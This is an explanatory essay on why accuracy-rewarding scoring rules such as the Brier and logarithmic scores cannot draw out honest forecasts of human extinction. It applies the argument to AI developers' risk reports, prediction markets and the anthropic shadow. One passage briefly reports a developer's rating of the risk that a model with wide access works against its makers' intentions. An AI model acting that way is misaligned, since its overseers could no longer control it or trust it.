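# Why rewards for accuracy fail when the forecast is of human extinction

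## How probability reports are normally scored

A risk report states the probability that a given catastrophe will happen by a given date and gives the reasoning behind it. Suppose an AI developer reports to a regulator that its newest system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. The regulator can't directly check what the company's staff believe. They may believe 1%, or they may believe 5% and have written 1% because it looks better. The problem is how to get the reporter, meaning the person or company that states the probability, to give the number it really believes.

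For most events, the usual way to score a probability report is to wait for the outcome and then pay the forecaster by a formula that rewards accuracy. Under this formula, forecasters earn the most money on average by reporting the probability they believe. The method fails for human extinction, and for any collapse so complete that no institution survives to settle payments. Such an event may not happen within any useful period, and if it does, nobody will be left to pay or collect.

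### What developers have to state today

Laws and bills on advanced AI mostly call for something less precise than a probability. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and lists four duties they all share: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. Assessing risk here largely means identifying the dangerous things a model might be able to do.

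California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is typical. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, by default every three months (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company could state the risk as a probability or describe it in prose. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces this arrangement to an earlier California policy report. New York and Illinois have since taken up similar frameworks.

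The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. That comparison requires at least a rough probability, but the definition doesn't require anyone to write it down. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a measure on risk tiers that makes risk estimates optional. Under that measure, companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models.

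The companies' own policies follow the same pattern. Of the twelve that METR counted in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. These thresholds are easier to check than a probability of catastrophe because a laboratory can test the model now. But the test doesn't measure the chance that someone will misuse the model. A model may be able to help a poisoner for years without any poisoner using it. Proposals for fuller disclosure have had a similar emphasis. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share evaluation results and records of accidents and near misses, all of which describe past events.

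Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further than most companies by publishing what it calls Risk Reports every three to six months. When it introduced them, Anthropic (2026) said they would "quantify risk". But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out what the reports must contain, calls for an "overall risk assessment" without requiring a figure, and Anthropic has given its headline ratings in words. It rated the overall risk for its Mythos Preview model "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is roughly the danger that a model given wide access works against its makers' intentions. Outside reviewers can argue with the reasoning behind such a rating, as METR (2026) did over an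 earlier "very low".

Nobody can score a company's statement that the risk of a catastrophe is "low". Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean one chance in twenty and another takes it to mean one in ten thousand. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, both will think the company was right, and if a catastrophe comes, the company can say that "low" never meant zero. Numerical forecasts have come from other sources, including forecasting platforms, which are websites where people state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The platforms can ask for numbers because they have a way of scoring them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) mentions forecasts of nuclear war, the course of the coronavirus pandemic and global catastrophe.

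### Two formulas that favour honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which reporters get the best expected payment by stating the probability they believe. The expected payment is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the reporter thinks each one is. Two such rules are in common use. Here, *r* is the probability the reporter states, *p* is the probability the reporter believes, and *x* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

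The Brier score is the squared gap between statement and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (*r* − *x*)²

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to whatever in fact occurred. It is never above zero, and higher is better:

Logarithmic score = ln *r* if the event happened, ln(1 − *r*) if it did not

To see why the Brier score favours honesty, take its expected value. The reporter thinks that the event will happen with probability *p*, in which case the score is (1 − *r*)², and that it will fail to happen with probability 1 − *p*, in which case the score is *r*². So

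expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the reporter cannot change it. The second is the square of the difference between the probability the reporter states and the one the reporter believes. It is zero when the two are equal, and overstating the probability increases the expected penalty as much as understating it by the same amount.

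Suppose an engineer believes there is a 20% chance that her company will recall a child's car seat by the end of next year. The table gives her Brier scores for three probabilities she could report.

| Probability she states | Score if there is a recall | Score if there is no recall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

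The forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes it is 20% and the company pays her $1,000 multiplied by one minus the score, she expects $840 for reporting 20%, $817.50 for 5% and $800 for 0%.

In the no-recall column, however, saying 0% earns her more than giving her true estimate of 20%, and she thinks no recall is 80% likely. Her only reason to say 20% is that, if a recall does come, having said 0% would cost her the whole $1,000. The only incentive not to understate a risk therefore comes from payments made after the bad event has happened.

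The logarithmic score ranks her three options in the same order but penalizes false certainty more heavily. Her expected score is about −0.50 if she says 20%, about −0.64 if she says 5%, and minus infinity if she says 0%, because the logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero. Nobody can collect an infinite fine, so anyone who pays forecasters by this rule has to forbid reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

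This difference matters more as events get rarer. If the developer really believes the probability is 1%, reporting 0% instead worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01², or one ten-thousandth. If the regulator pays $1 million multiplied by one minus the score, the lie costs the developer an expected $100, which is too little to deter a company with a product to release. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% worsens the expected logarithmic score by about a quarter, but the expected Brier score by less than 1%. Both rules are proper, but for a rare catastrophe a regulator would still have good reason to choose the logarithmic one and to attach a large payment to it.

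### What the method takes for granted

The engineer's table relies on three conditions, all so ordinary in the case of a car seat that it is easy to miss them.

The event has to resolve by a known date. Resolution is when somebody officially settles whether the event happened, and the horizon is the date by which it must happen to count. Here the horizon is the end of next year. A recall can settle the question any day before then, but the absence of a recall can't be confirmed until the horizon, so a reporter who gave a low number has to wait the full term to be paid for being right. The question also needs careful wording, and if the company quietly offers refunds without announcing a recall, somebody with authority must decide whether that counts.

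A reward for accuracy also requires someone who can pay it and someone who can collect it. The engineer's employer must still be solvent after a recall, and she or her heirs must be alive to receive the money. For long horizons, a sponsor can place the money with a bank or trustee, but this only helps if banks and trustees still exist when the payment is due.

The last condition is that money must be worth the same to the reporter whether or not the event happens, because the formula for the expected score weights the two outcomes only by their probabilities. This condition holds for an outside consultant with no stake in car seats. It does not quite hold for the engineer if a recall would lead to her losing her job. She would then need the money more if there were a recall, so she could gain by stating somewhat more than 20%. Such distortions are often small enough to ignore, or a sponsor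 can avoid them by choosing reporters with no other stake in the outcome. The condition fails completely for extinction, since a payment made afterwards is worth nothing to anybody.

Even on ordinary questions, a badly designed platform can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed. They also pointed out that tournaments on Metaculus, another such site, paid money only for the top few places, which gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities to finish near the top.

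### Catastrophes that leave somebody to pay

How far the three conditions hold for a catastrophe depends on which institutions survive it. A survivable catastrophe is a very large disaster after which courts, regulators and money still work. An extinction-level outcome is human extinction, or a collapse so complete that no institution remains to settle payments.

Almost everything that American legislators mean by catastrophic risk can be survivable, so forecasts of it can still be scored. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion across the current American bills. Factory explosions have caused that much harm without preventing courts from opening the next morning. Scoring can continue even through a far larger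 disaster. Anthropic's policy uses COVID-19 as its benchmark for the harm that novel biological weapons might do, and during that pandemic forecasters kept making predictions about it, health agencies kept publishing the figures, and forecasting questions resolved on schedule.

Scoring a developer on a survivable catastrophe would still be hard. The event is rare, so the expected penalty for a dishonest number is small unless the stakes are enormous. Resolving the forecast could also take a long time, because the FRONTIER Act's definition covers harm to which a model "will materially contribute", and after a cyberattack or an outbreak the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute that its model had contributed. The company might also be bankrupt by the time the court ruled. Yet insurers and judges regularly deal with problems like these. A regulator could take a large deposit and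 name an arbiter in advance, then pay by the logarithmic rule.

None of those remedies helps with extinction, and the word "catastrophe" does not show which kind of event a reporter means. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and that it handles the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 separately. Two developers could therefore both write "1%" for very different events if one used the statutory definitions and the other used Anthropic's.

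A single probability can also cover both survivable catastrophe and extinction. Suppose the developer's 1% combines a 0.9% chance of a survivable catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of extinction. A regulator who receives only the total cannot tell how much of it can later be scored and rewarded. It would be better to ask for the two figures separately and apply the scoring rule only to the first.

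## Why a reward paid after extinction cannot draw out an honest number

Suppose a regulator applies the Brier score to extinction. It asks a forecaster how likely humanity is to die out by the end of 2050 and promises to pay her, on that date, $1,000 multiplied by one minus her score. She believes the probability is 10%. If humanity survives, she will collect $990 for having said 10% and $1,000 for having said 0%. If humanity dies out, she will collect nothing, whichever answer she gave. Since she thinks survival is 90% likely, she expects to collect $891 on average if she honestly says 10% and $900 if she says 0%.

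On an ordinary question, with the same belief, she would expect $910 for saying 10% and $900 for saying 0%. Honesty therefore raises her expected payment by $10, whereas on the extinction question it lowers the payment she can expect to spend by $9. The scoring rule is the same, and the only difference is that she can't spend the money she would be owed if extinction happened.

### The argument in four premises

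1. The size of the reward depends only on the probability the reporter states and on whether the catastrophe happens, and a proper scoring rule sets it.
2. The reporter receives the reward after the outcome is known.
3. After the catastrophe the reward is worth nothing to her.
4. She states whichever probability gives the reward the highest expected worth.

By premise 3, the payment after a catastrophe drops out of her calculation, which leaves the payment for survival multiplied by the probability she assigns to survival. Under a proper rule, the survival payment grows as the stated risk falls, so her best report is zero, whatever she believes. Her belief affects only how much she expects to earn. If she thought extinction 90% likely, she would expect to earn $19 by saying so and $100 by saying 0%.

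Switching to the logarithmic rule doesn't help, because its heavier penalty for false certainty applies only if the event happens. The forecaster will state the lowest number the regulator accepts. The reward also gives her no reason to study the question. A month of research might move her belief from 10% to 30%, but her best report would still be zero.

### When money keeps some of its worth

Premise 3 describes an extreme case. After most disasters money is still worth something, and the number *w* expresses how much: it is what a unit of payment is worth to the reporter after the catastrophe, relative to its worth if there is none. For ordinary events *w* is 1, and for extinction it is 0. Let *p* be the probability she believes and *r* the one she states, and write *S*₁(*r*) for the payment if the catastrophe happens and *S*₀(*r*) for the payment if it does not. She then chooses *r* to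 maximize

*pw* · *S*₁(*r*) + (1 − *p*) · *S*₀(*r*)

The two weights, *pw* and 1 − *p*, add up to one only if *w* is 1. Dividing both by their sum doesn't change which report is best, and it turns the expression into the expected payment of an ordinary reporter who believes the probability is *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*). A proper rule leads that ordinary reporter to state her belief. So, under any proper rule,

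best report = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) works out the slopes of every smooth proper rule. Under any such rule, raising *r* slightly increases the catastrophe payment in proportion to 1 − *r* and reduces the survival payment in proportion to *r*. The reporter stops raising *r* where *pw*(1 − *r*) equals (1 − *p*)*r*, and solving for *r* gives the same formula as above.

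The result is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her stated odds are her true odds multiplied by *w*.

| Worth of money after the catastrophe (*w*) | Best report if she believes 10% | Best report if she believes 50% | Multiple of the catastrophe payment that restores honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2% | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
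| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | no finite multiple |

When money is worth more after the event than without it, the forecaster reports too high a probability instead. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would mean far more to her if he did, because they could enjoy it together. If each dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, a reward based on the Brier score would lead her to report 90%, turning her true odds of 1 to 9 into stated odds of 9 to 1.

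After a survivable catastrophe, *w* could be above or below 1. A forecaster who has lost her house needs each dollar more, while one in a city with empty shops has little use for money. The value of the reward also depends on its currency. An Australian commenter on the LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* had thought of betting on nuclear war. The commenter expected Australia's government to keep working better than nearly any other, but the markets pay in US dollars.

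If one question covers both survivable catastrophe and extinction, the forecaster's best report leaves out the chance of extinction. For the developer whose 1% combines a 0.9% chance of a survivable catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of extinction, *w* averages 0.9 if money keeps its full worth after a survivable catastrophe and has none after extinction. The developer's best report is then 0.9%.

### Paying more after the catastrophe

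A sponsor who knows *w* can fix the rule by multiplying the catastrophe payment by 1/*w* and leaving the survival payment unchanged. The 1/*w* cancels the *w*, so the reporter does best by stating her belief. If a disaster would cut money's value to a tenth, the sponsor offers ten times as much and has to keep that sum somewhere the disaster won't reach.

At *w* = 0 the repair would take an infinite payment, and money is worth nothing to the dead. The sponsor could instead multiply the survival payment by *w*, which produces the same ratio between the two payments, but for extinction this means paying nothing in either case. The reporter then has no financial reason to prefer her honest number to any other.

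A regulator can work backwards from the report to the reporter's belief only if *w* is above 0. If *w* is 0.1 and she reports 1.1%, the regulator can calculate that she believes 10%. If *w* is 0, every belief short of certainty produces the same report, so the regulator can't infer her belief from it.

Even for survivable catastrophes, the repair works only if the sponsor estimates *w* accurately. If the sponsor assumes a tenth and the truth is a hundredth, a reporter who believes 10% will still say 1.1%. Large payments can also distort reports when people dislike risk. In Burkina Faso, Armantier and Treich asked 301 current and former university students to judge the probabilities of dice rolls. One group played for ten times the control group's payments, up to slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. Its answers were closer to one half, and so further from the truth, than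 the control group's.

### The price of a contract on extinction

The formula in *w* also gives the price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by a given date. A safe deposit pays $1 on that date whether or not humanity is extinct. To a trader who cares only about expected worth, the contract is worth *pw* and the deposit *pw* + 1 − *p*, so she will pay at most *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*) of a deposit for each contract. When *w* = 0, the price is zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely.

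The LessWrong post applies this point to prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Anyone can buy "No" on extinction without fear of losing, which the post suggests is largely why the big commercial markets Polymarket and Kalshi don't list the question. Manifold, which uses play money, does have such questions. A trader commenting on one of them complained that the incentive for accuracy, normally the great strength of these markets, becomes a drawback there.

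Extinction risk also distorts the prices of contracts on other subjects, because a trader who ignores the outcomes in which she is dead will price every contract by its probability given survival. The post gives the example of a contract on whether the next James Bond will be British. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction before settlement at 10% overall but at 5% if the actor is British, because she thinks that world would be calmer. The contract is then worth 0.95/0.9 times its ordinary price to her, so she would pay 71 cents instead of 67. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) proves the parallel result for financial assets, whose relative prices reflect only beliefs about outcomes in which money has some worth.

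### What older theory says about beliefs and money

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler addressed the general problem in a 1988 article on how an expert's stated probability depends on her utility (how much she values different amounts of money) and on any other stake she has in the event. They compare lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of drawing out a probability. The article is reprinted in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999).

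If the expert values every extra dollar equally, lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes all draw out her true belief. If extra dollars matter less to her as she grows richer, lotteries still work as long as she has no other stake in the event, but scoring rules and promissory notes work only in the limit as the payments shrink towards zero. If she does have another stake, all three can fail. With extinction, even the first result fails, because money is worth nothing to her once she is dead, even if she values every dollar equally while she is alive.

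Armantier and Treich tested a much milder stake. They paid some participants a bonus if the event occurred, so an extra franc would matter less to them in that case, which puts *w* somewhat below 1. These participants stated lower probabilities than the control group, and lower still when the bonus was four times as large. The effect was smaller than the theory predicted, and it was hard to see in forecasts of the least likely events, which were the closest in the experiment to a forecast of catastrophe.

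Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of money to a person depends on what happens in the world as well as on how much she has. In that case, nobody can work out her beliefs from her bets alone. Tsakas proves that if her belief changes and the value of money in each outcome is rescaled to compensate, she will make the same choices. A reporter who believes 10% and has a *w* of 0.1 will state 1.1% under every proper rule. So will one who believes 1.1% and has a *w* of 1, and nobody can tell the two apart by changing the schedule of payments.

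Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives people's probabilities from their choices, avoided the difficulty by assuming that money is worth the same in every outcome. He admitted to the game theorist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

Economists have proposed several other methods. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, showed how to derive beliefs and utilities together by adding hypothetical choices, which people make supposing that the probabilities are already given. This works in theory, but a regulator can't pay anyone according to a hypothetical choice, so a company with a reason to distort its number could distort those answers too. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, proposed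 an experiment that uses real payments, and Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, proposed two more procedures. According to Tsakas, Karni's design and one of Jaffray and Karni's procedures approach the true belief only as the payments grow without limit. For extinction they never get any closer, because a payment of any size is worth nothing to the reporter.

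Tsakas's own method needs neither enormous payments nor an estimate of *w*. The paralysed man could enter a trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which. She cares very much whether he recovers, but given the outcome, she has no stake in which treatment he got. So a researcher can use an ordinary scoring rule to pay her for two conditional probabilities: that he got the placebo if he recovers, and that he got it if he doesn't.

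Suppose she answers 25% and 56.25%. The overall chance of a placebo is 50%, and her two answers, weighted by his chances of recovering and not recovering, average to 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 20%. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial.

A regulator might be able to adapt this to a survivable catastrophe, since the method works for any *w* above zero. But the reporter must be able to benefit from a payment in either outcome. For extinction, one of the two questions would be conditional on everyone dying, and nobody could reward the answer.

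### Heirs, altruists and slow collapses

People care about money they won't live to spend, which is why they buy life insurance. If a disaster kills the reporter but not her children, *w* stays above zero. The LessWrong post makes the same exception for debts, since a dead bettor's surviving dependents may have to pay what she owed. Extinction also kills her heirs and anyone who might have benefited if she had left the money to charity.

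*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a forum post about using betting markets to judge the largest risks, raises a better objection to premise 3. Some disasters that people call existential would leave survivors. Others, such as a nuclear winter, might take a long time to kill everyone. Markets would probably collapse, but they might not. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested bets involving tickets to refuges, which would be valuable even if money became worthless.

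These possibilities make *w* positive for some disasters. If there is a one in twenty chance that anybody will honour a contract afterwards, and the money would then be as useful as ever, *w* is 0.05 and a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 10% will report about 0.6%. A sponsor could correct for that by paying twenty times as much, or by paying in tickets. But the price of a refuge ticket reflects only disasters that people inside the refuge would survive, and the regulator wanted to know the chance of one that kills them as well.

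Money might also lose its value if things went very well. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, another forum post, lists both extreme utopia and extinction among the conditions that would make a bet hard to settle. If everyone could have whatever they wanted, a payment for survival would mean little to the forecaster. She would gain less by putting the chance of extinction at zero, but only because she would care less about the reward.

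Altruism is mainly a challenge to premise 4. Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a market whose description proposes a way to score such forecasts, concedes that people may already have a very strong incentive to give accurate information when it could help avert the destruction of everything they value. Some forecasters surely feel this, but their motive comes from what others will do with the number, and they would have it without any reward. It also gives them a reason to report whatever number leads to the best decision, which may not be their honest estimate. A forecaster who believes 10% and expects officials to halve her number has a reason to say 20%.

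### The reporter who values honesty

Premise 4 also leaves out people who simply dislike stating a number they don't believe. Suppose that misreporting costs such a person *a*(*r* − *p*)², measured in the same units as the reward, where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike. She feels this cost as soon as she files the report, whether or not humanity survives. Under the Brier score the reward is 1 − *r*² if humanity survives and worthless otherwise, so she maximizes

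(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) − *a*(*r* − *p*)²

At the best report, the reward she would lose by going slightly higher equals the discomfort she would save, which means that (1 − *p*)*r* = *a*(*p* − *r*). Therefore

best report = *ap* / (1 − *p* + *a*)

If she believes the probability is 10% and *a* = 1, she reports 5.3%. With a full reward of $1,000, *a* = 1 means she would give up $10 to avoid reporting 0% when she believes 10%. For her to report 9%, *a* would have to be about eight times as large.

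Without a reward, she would have said 10%. The reward moves her report away from that figure, and a larger reward moves it further. If the regulator multiplies the reward by ten, her best report falls to 1%. The exact figures depend on the squared penalty, but the direction mostly doesn't. If very small departures from the truth cause her almost no discomfort, she will always depart from it a little to collect more money. Only someone who has a fixed rule against misreporting, or whose discomfort rises sharply with even the smallest misstatement, would still report honestly.

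There is some evidence that reports can be less biased when accuracy is not rewarded. Armantier and Treich paid one group a flat fee and asked its members to answer as if the scoring rule applied. Their answers were less biased than the control group's, but noisier and with more mistakes. Armantier and Treich conclude that hypothetical payments may be preferable for a researcher willing to accept more noise to reduce bias. But those participants had no reason to misstate the odds of a dice roll. A developer with a product to release may have several reasons to misstate the odds of extinction, and would still have them if the regulator withdrew the reward.

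### Which premises a new scheme can drop

Since the conclusion follows from the four premises, a scheme that pays for honest numbers about extinction has to drop at least one of them. A regulator can do little about premises 3 and 4, which concern the nature of the catastrophe and the character of the reporter, but it can redesign the payment scheme, which premises 1 and 2 describe.

Premise 2 does not hold when payment is made in advance, as in the bet on the end of the world between the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Caplan described on Econlib (2017). It also does not hold when beliefs are inferred from interest rates, because people who expect the world to end can borrow and spend beforehand.

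The other main proposals drop premise 1 by tying the reward to something besides the catastrophe. A sponsor can score forecasts of smaller events that will resolve, compare forecasters with one another, ask experts to judge the estimate later, or examine how the forecaster reached it. Under Manifold's proposal, a panel of experts meeting in 2100 would estimate how likely humanity's survival had been as of January 2024, and that estimate would settle the market. Forecasters would still be paid only if humanity survived, but reporting zero risk would no longer automatically be best, because a forecaster who stated too low a risk could lose money to one who came closer to the panel's figure.

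## Why survival so far says little about who was right

Even if money kept its full value after extinction, so that a regulator could use an ordinary scoring rule, the regulator would still have to wait for a result. For most questions about extinction, the result comes too late to influence anyone, or never comes. In the meantime, the regulator can observe only that humanity has survived so far, which is very little evidence about which forecaster was right.

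### Questions that close too late or never

The question "Will AI ever cause human extinction?" has no deadline. It could resolve yes on any day but could never resolve no, because however long humanity survives, extinction could still come later. A forecaster who gave a low probability would therefore never be rewarded for it. Nobody could collect a reward after extinction either, so the question gives her no financial reason to prefer any number. Even if she could collect then, she would be paid only after a yes, so her best report would be 100%, whatever she believed.

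A closing date solves that problem, but it has to be late enough to cover the risk the regulator cares about. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), a question on Metaculus, uses January 2100. By late 2025 about 1,800 people had answered, and the site's forecast was a 1% chance of extinction. A forecaster who was 30 when the question opened would be 112 when it resolves.

Other questions on the site run for centuries. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), people predict when the last human will die. The question accepts forecasts until 2250 and resolves in 2300. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) resolves in 3001. Both questions apply only if humanity has died out, so neither will apply if people are still alive to resolve it.

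Delay also shrinks the reward. At 3% interest, a dollar due in 2100, roughly 74 years from now, is worth about 11 cents today. At 5%, it is worth less than 3 cents. With $1 million at stake under the Brier rule, a developer can expect to lose $100 by reporting 0% instead of 1%. If the payment is due in 2100, that loss is worth about $11 today at 3% interest.

A sponsor can offset the discount by investing the stakes until the question resolves. *Mantic Monday* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates the effect for a market on a hundred-year question. An index fund growing at 5% a year multiplies the stake by 131 over the century. A trader who also corrects a 5% error in the market's price ends up with 138 times her stake, which adds about 0.05 percentage points to her annual return. If she had put the same effort into finding shares that grow by 6% a year, she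 would have had 339 times her stake.

She could also sell early. In Alexander's example, a trader buys a contract on global warming by 2121 for 50 cents and sells it for 80 cents after a decade of rising temperatures has persuaded other people. He points out that this works only if the evidence arrives gradually. A sudden catastrophe might give no such warning. Even a trader who sells at a profit earns it by predicting what other traders will come to believe.

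A regulator could avoid the long wait by asking forecasters every January whether humanity will die out that year. They would collect their rewards within twelve months, with little discount for the delay. But each year's result would give almost no information about who was right.

### What a safe year is worth as evidence

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose one reporter puts the hazard rate of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first gives humanity a probability of 0.99^*t* of surviving *t* years, and the second gives it 0.999^*t*. The second probability divided by the first measures how strongly survival favours the lower figure. The last column of the table shows how confident a regulator should be in the lower figure if it initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right.

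| Years survived | Chance of surviving if the rate is 1% | Chance of surviving if the rate is 0.1% | Factor favouring 0.1% | Confidence in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 | 71% |

The two reporters' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, yet after a century the regulator still can't be confident which was closer. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 330 years.

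Ordinary safety regulators don't have to wait like this because they can watch many cases at once. If the same two people disagreed about explosions at a thousand similar chemical plants, one year without an explosion at any of them would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 8,500. With extinction, we can watch only one planet. Extinction itself would be the strongest evidence a single year could provide, because it is ten times as likely at the higher rate, but nobody would be left to observe it.

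Each safe year also favours whoever gave the lowest number, so someone who said zero would be slightly ahead of both of the others. If the true probability is 1%, reporting zero worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, and all of that loss comes from the one case in a hundred where the event happens. In the other ninety-nine, zero gets the better score. Over a long list of separate 1% risks, the honest forecaster scores better overall only if more than one in 200 of them happen, and she would need more than a thousand risks to be 95% sure of winning.

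Statisticians know a similar problem from forecasts of storms and financial crises. After a disaster, people look back at who predicted it, and someone who predicts disaster every year looks brilliant. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) argues that standard scoring methods break down when the judge considers only the extreme events. When outcomes depend far more on chance than on anything forecasters could have known, judging forecasts this way is bound to discredit skilful forecasters. With extinction the bias is reversed, because the judge sees only the cases in which nothing happened, and the person who never predicts disaster looks better than they should.

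### The anthropic shadow

Geologists can find traces of eruptions and impacts that killed most species, but nobody can find traces of an event that permanently ended all life on their own planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that no survivor could observe.

In their simplest model, *P* is the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives if it comes. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Out of a thousand planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption, so 550 planets would have people to study the rocks. Only 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two,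 so survivors who relied on the geological record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general the factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to the argument by physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have caused even more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth. If one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would exist to make this argument.

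Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He compares the problem to that of a man who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. The man's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. This time it never barks, so there were probably few heads. But the man has counted the heads himself, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, someone who knows how many eruptions there have been learns nothing more about their frequency from the fact that none was fatal.

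The numbers in the volcano example show the same thing. Suppose a planet has gone through eleven periods with one eruption, which was not fatal. That history is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven as it is if the chance is one in two. The value of *Q* makes no difference, because it changes both likelihoods by the same factor. Survivors who already know that the chance is one in two can use the factor of 5.5 to work out how few eruptions to expect in their past, but they can't use it to correct an observed frequency. If the chance really were one in two, a planet would have only about one chance in 700 of getting through eleven periods, so the existence of survivors is already strong evidence of a lower rate. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect.

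Thomas's argument depends on a disputed view about what people can learn from their own existence. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and whose life never depended on its volcanoes. She would treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that an Earthling who knows the same facts should agree with her, because learning "I am the one on Earth" adds no information about volcanoes. He expects more resistance to the claim that ordinary reasoning about chance still applies when the chance event determines how many observers there will be. Even so, his account of the volcano example is better, because the shadow argument treats survival as given when it is part of the evidence.

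The dispute makes little difference for the reporters who said 1% and 0.1%. If Thomas is right, ten years of survival favour the lower figure by a factor of 1.1, and if survival is no evidence at all, the factor is 1. The dispute matters far more over longer periods. Thomas cites a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who found that humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour an annual extinction rate of one in 100 million over a rate of about one in 14,000 by a factor of a million. But their model assumes a constant rate of natural extinction. Nearly all of those years passed without any advanced AI, so we can't use them to show that a forecast of 1% a year from AI is too high.

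Thomas's argument does not fix the scoring rule either. It concerns what people should believe once they know they have survived, and a forecaster who accepts it can still earn the most by reporting a zero probability of extinction.

### Whether a government should use a number nobody can score

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic. She can point to the record of similar events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. She can calculate the risk from a trusted theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Otherwise, she can only offer her judgment and ask people to trust it because of her past success.

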